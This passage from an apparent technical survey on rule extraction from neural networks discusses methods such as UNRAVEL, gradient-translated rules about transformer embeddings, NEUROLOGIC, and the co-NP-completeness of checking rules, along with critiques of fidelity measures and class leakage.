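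A discrepancy in the printed counts weakens this example. They add up to 2,135 posts for the original features but 2,114 for the signed ones, so the two lists do not cover exactly the same posts. Only seven of the about 1,600 posts on other topics are missing. Both exceptions could be among those seven, but that is unlikely.

The gold-class list also provides evidence against a strong leak, since none of its conditions uses −1. If the signs of words like "just" had revealed the target as clearly in the training posts as they seem to in the test posts, RIPPER would probably have used them. And if the leak were complete, it would not take 15 rules to find 64% of the electronics posts. Most likely, leakage helped particular rules but did not produce the overall result.

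### Hospital notes and film reviews

In 2020, Sushil and colleagues tested UNRAVEL, the version for recurrent networks, more strictly than their 2018 method. They learned the rules from training documents and measured fidelity on test documents, because they had come to see the 2018 rules' failure to generalise to unseen examples as a limitation.

Two of the three real tasks are to diagnose sepsis from the MIMIC-III hospital notes, with labels taken from diagnostic codes. One uses the last discharge note of each of 58,028 patients. The other leaves out discharge notes and a few other types, and uses the last remaining note of each of 52,691 patients. About one patient in ten has sepsis. The third task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the classifiers are LSTMs.

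| Task | Classifier's performance | Fidelity of UNRAVEL (%) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | F-score 0.68 | 97.9 | 16 |
| Other hospital notes | F-score 0.60 | 77.3 | 196 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy 84.1% | 80.2 | 87 |

Fidelity here is an F-score averaged over the two classes, so always giving the same answer would score less than 50%. A set of 825 rules learned without gradients, from the presence of frequent skipgrams, reached 61.7% fidelity on the discharge notes. On the other two tasks, that method had not finished after several weeks.

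The discharge classifier is easy to summarise but not very good. Its F-score for the septic class alone is 0.41. The first rule shows what it relies on:

IF "sepsis major surgical" = ++ THEN septic (209/209)

Discharge notes often name the disease. The word "sepsis" appears in the notes of 70% of septic patients and 13% of the others, and the classifier had learned to detect the word. Sushil and colleagues suggest deleting such mentions before training a new classifier, so that it has to learn something more general. In the second task, only 17% of septic patients' notes mention sepsis, compared with 6% of the others'. The classifier for this task performs worse, and the rules extracted from it are longer and less faithful.

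Because there are only two classes and the target is the predicted class, these rules may have the same leakage suspected in the rules from the synthetic sepsis data. If a note contained "sepsis major surgical" but the network classified it as non-septic, the phrase could have a negative score, and the rule would then not cover the note. The rule's record of 209 out of 209 therefore does not show that the phrase is enough for a septic prediction. The film rules have the same weakness. One of them assigns a review to "negative" if "?" is "++" and is correct for 81 of 82 reviews, but a question mark in a review that the network classified as positive might well have had a negative score.

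The leak cannot be complete, though, because fidelity would then be close to 100% on every task. A word whose sign reveals the prediction helps only in documents that contain it, and only if it scores high enough for UNRAVEL to keep it. The film reviews are single sentences, so few words occur in many of them.

For the film reviews, Sushil and colleagues also tried Anchors, an existing method that looks for words whose presence is enough to keep a prediction from changing. Its fidelity was 70.3%, about ten points lower than UNRAVEL's. But it used only 10 rules against UNRAVEL's 87, and anyone can apply them by reading the review, whereas UNRAVEL's require running the network and computing gradients. Some of the Anchors rules give little insight, however. One calls a review negative if it contains "the", and another calls it positive if it contains "a". UNRAVEL's rules matched the correct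 labels 71% of the time, 13 points less often than the classifier.

### An embedding dimension as the target

The method in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) avoids class outputs. It starts with a transformer, a network that uses learned "attention" weights to combine information from different parts of the input. The transformer turns a patient's record into a vector $z$ of 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers, from which a final layer predicts the outcome.

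A decision tree then learns rules about the vector. One of them is

IF $z_5 > 0.44$ AND $z_{11} \le -0.21$ THEN diabetic

which means nothing to a doctor. To translate it, Lotfian Delouee and colleagues differentiate the dimensions in the rule with respect to each measurement $x_m$ in the record:

$$s_{mj} = \left| \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_m} \right| \cdot |x_m|$$

They average this score over the dimensions in the rule and over the test patients it covers, and combine it with the transformer's attention weights. The five highest-ranked measurements go to a second decision tree, at most two levels deep, which learns to recognise the training patients covered by the original rule. Its best leaf becomes the translated rule:

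IF glucose > 127.5 mg/dL AND body mass index > 29.8 THEN diabetic

The target is a dimension such as $z_5$ regardless of which class the network predicts, the absolute value discards the sign, and the final rule contains only original measurements. The predicted class therefore cannot leak into the rule through signs, and a doctor can apply the rule using a patient's chart. The study comes close to the remedy described earlier, in which gradients select the features and the rule inducer uses their original values.

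The software rescales each numeric measurement so that its average is 0. Multiplying by $|x_m|$ therefore gives no weight to a measurement on which a patient is exactly average, however much the network responds to it. The first decision tree learns the patients' actual outcomes, so the published scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to the transformer.

The scores themselves need some explanation. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call them AUROC, like the ranking measure in the watermark experiment, but calculate them as

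$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2},$$

where sensitivity is the share of patients in the class whom the rule covers, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it leaves out. The more usual name is balanced accuracy. For a rule that either applies or does not, the two quantities coincide, but the numbers are not comparable with the AUROC of a classifier that outputs probabilities. The measure also penalises narrow rules. One that covers 10% of diabetic patients and nobody else scores only 0.55, barely above the 0.5 of a rule that covers nobody.

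The table shows averages over all selected rules and all four vector lengths. "Direct rules" come from a decision tree trained on the original measurements.

| Dataset | Records | Direct rules | Rules about $z$ | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy | 184 | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
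| Adult census income | 48,842 | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| CDC diabetes survey | 253,680 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| US hospital readmissions | 101,766 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

Translated rules beat direct rules on five of the six datasets, by 0.04 to 0.23. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues attribute this to the transformer processing all the measurements together, whereas a decision tree selects them one at a time.

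On the CDC survey, the translated rules have a balanced accuracy of 0.758, while the original rules about $z$ have 0.549. A perfect translation would cover the same patients as the original and get the same score, so these translations must cover many patients that the originals do not. The translated rules apply to 15% to 40% of test patients, while the originals apply to only 5% to 15%. The translations' broader coverage raises their balanced accuracy. They may be better rules, but it is hard to call them explanations of the originals.

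The breadth of the rules also makes it hard to tell how much the gradients contributed, because the small translation trees use class weights that encourage broad rules. A fair baseline would fit the same kind of two-level, weighted tree directly to the patients' outcomes, or give the translation step five measurements chosen at random. Without such a control, we can't rule out that the gains over direct rules could come largely from the second tree.

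The first weak result is for heart disease, where the rules about $z$ score 0.985 but only 0.717 after translation. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues think the separation depends on small contributions from many measurements, which two conditions cannot capture. They also warn that the 0.985 may be partly luck, since they used a single random split and tested on only about 60 patients, a fifth of the 303 records.

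The published heart rule also appears to be reversed. It predicts disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, a change in the heart trace during exercise, is at most 1.4. Doctors regard more ST depression as a warning sign. The rule scores 0.73 against the labels, so the labels for disease and no disease were probably swapped in the copy of the dataset used.

The other weak case is adrenoleukodystrophy, a genetic disease of the nervous system. The direct rules score 0.986 and the translated ones 0.862. The data consist of 1,811 measurements, mostly of fats in the blood, and a few of these separate the severity levels almost perfectly by themselves, so the transformer could add little. With 184 records and five levels, some levels can have only a handful of test patients. The direct method found no rule for two of the levels, and its average leaves them out.

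The rankings of measurements were at least stable. On the Pima data, glucose ranked first with all four vector lengths, and body mass index and age were close behind. All three are well-known risk factors for diabetes, so the ranking is plausible, but this doesn't prove that it describes the network.

### Gradients and transformers

Other recent work still uses class outputs but extracts rules from transformers. In *An Interpretable Framework Applying Protein Words to Predict Protein-Small Molecule Complementary Pairing*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict which of 4,876 chemical fragments tend to occur in the molecules that bind to a protein. Its input is a sequence of "protein words", groups of 5 to 20 amino acids that seem to belong together. The model has a separate output for each fragment, and many fragments can be associated with one protein.

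To find rules for a fragment, they apply integrated gradients to that fragment's output and sum the scores over each word's embedding dimensions. They then keep words, from the highest score down, until these account for half of the total positive score. Each kept word becomes a rule of the form "if the protein contains this word, it favours this fragment".

They do this only for fragments that the network predicts and the data confirm. For these fragments, the predicted class and the gold class are the same, so there is no need to choose between them as targets. The drawback is that the rules describe the network only where it is right and don't capture its false positives. Because the outputs are independent, the gradients of a probability and its logit also have the same signs.

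On proteins absent from the training data, 80.9% of the rules' positive predictions were correct, compared with 67.1% of the network's. But the rules scored lower than the network on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also takes missed fragments and correct rejections into account (0.171 compared with 0.213). They also scored lower on the other two test sets. There are 2,523,287 rules, each with a single condition. A chemist can look up the rules for a particular protein, but there are too many for anyone to read as a summary of the network.

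Known three-dimensional structures provide some outside evidence that the rules capture real chemistry. In these structures, 51% of the word-fragment pairs from the test proteins were within 15 ångströms of each other, compared with 30% of random pairs. This is weaker evidence that the rules describe how the network reaches its predictions.

Gao and colleagues instead use derivatives to compute their variables from the hidden states of a language model, the vectors it computes for each word at each layer. For layer $\ell$, they calculate a matrix $J_\ell$ of derivatives, which records how changes in a hidden state at that layer affect the final one, averaged over general text. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ estimates its contribution to the final state. The model's output layer converts this estimate into scores for words. If "worse" is among the top-scoring words anywhere in a message,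 the variable "worse" is 1 for that message, even if the word never appears in it.

The same matrix is used for every message and every class, so the choice of target cannot give the rule information about the predicted class. A rule with one such variable reproduces 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average over the six tasks, and a rule with 16 variables reproduces 88.8%. Always guessing the more common class would reproduce between 50% and 57%. On the five tasks with enough words for a comparison, a rule with a single variable reproduces 80.4% of decisions, compared with 74.6% for rules based on the presence of 32 actual words.

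But hidden states can contain the classifier's verdict as well as the evidence for it, and one experiment suggests that this happens easily. Gao and colleagues trained a small text reader to predict the 16 variables from the message, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. Training the reader on the classifier's verdicts as well raised its final fidelity from 91.1% to 93.3%, but it agreed slightly less often with the decisions that the rule made from the true variables. The gain came from shifting the predicted variables towards the verdict, which is the same encoding problem and can make the rule's conditions less meaningful.

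*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules without gradients. For each class, it finds the hidden units that best separate that class from the others, turns each unit into a yes-or-no condition with a threshold, and combines the conditions with a decision tree. On four small benchmarks, the rules had a fidelity of 90% to 93%, similar to the best earlier methods, and their conditions were shorter.

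They also applied the method to DistilBERT, a transformer with 66 million parameters, which sorted tweets into four emotions with 80.59% accuracy. Rules about its last layer reached 80.58%, but similar accuracy does not mean that the rules and the network agree on each tweet. The network has also done nearly all its computation by the last layer. Rules about the first layer were only 38.92% accurate.

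A rule about hidden units has to be translated into words before people can read it. Geng and colleagues do this by masking words in a tweet and recording which ones make a condition in the rule false when masked. For sadness, these include "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". Detecting sadness with the resulting words gives an F-score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an emotion dictionary, but is much less accurate than using the original hidden-unit rules.

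### Does a rule hold for every input?

All the fidelity figures above come from samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on samples from functional equivalence, where a simple model and the original agree on every possible input. Equivalence is easy to check for some models, such as two decision trees, which can be compared leaf by leaf in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some fixed power of their size).

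Checking whether a rule holds for every input is much harder for neural networks. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In the proof, Wurm converts a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking all such rules would therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

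A rule is easier to refute if it is known which ReLU units a counterexample switches on. The network then reduces to a linear function, and the counterexample can be found by solving linear inequalities. Without that knowledge, there may be very many combinations of units to try. This is a worst-case result, and a particular rule for a particular network may be easy to check.

Wurm also considers whole rule sets. Deciding whether the rules in a set contradict one another, or whether together they determine the output for every input, is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. A finite set of if-then rules with linear conditions cannot exactly determine a ReLU network's numerical output, such as its logits, unless that output is constant, because one can always alter the network slightly without breaking a rule. A long enough list of rules could describe the predicted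 class for every input, however, because a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.

These results cover rules about the inputs, and whether they extend to signed features depends on the target. Suppose a rule contains the condition "just" = −1. If the target is a logit, or the difference between two logits, its gradient is constant as long as the same ReLU units are active. The condition then fits into the same system of linear inequalities, so checking the rule should be no harder in principle than checking a rule about the inputs. If the target is a probability and there are three or more classes, the sign also depends on the softmax weights of the other classes. These involve exponentials of the logits, so Wurm's argument no longer applies directly.
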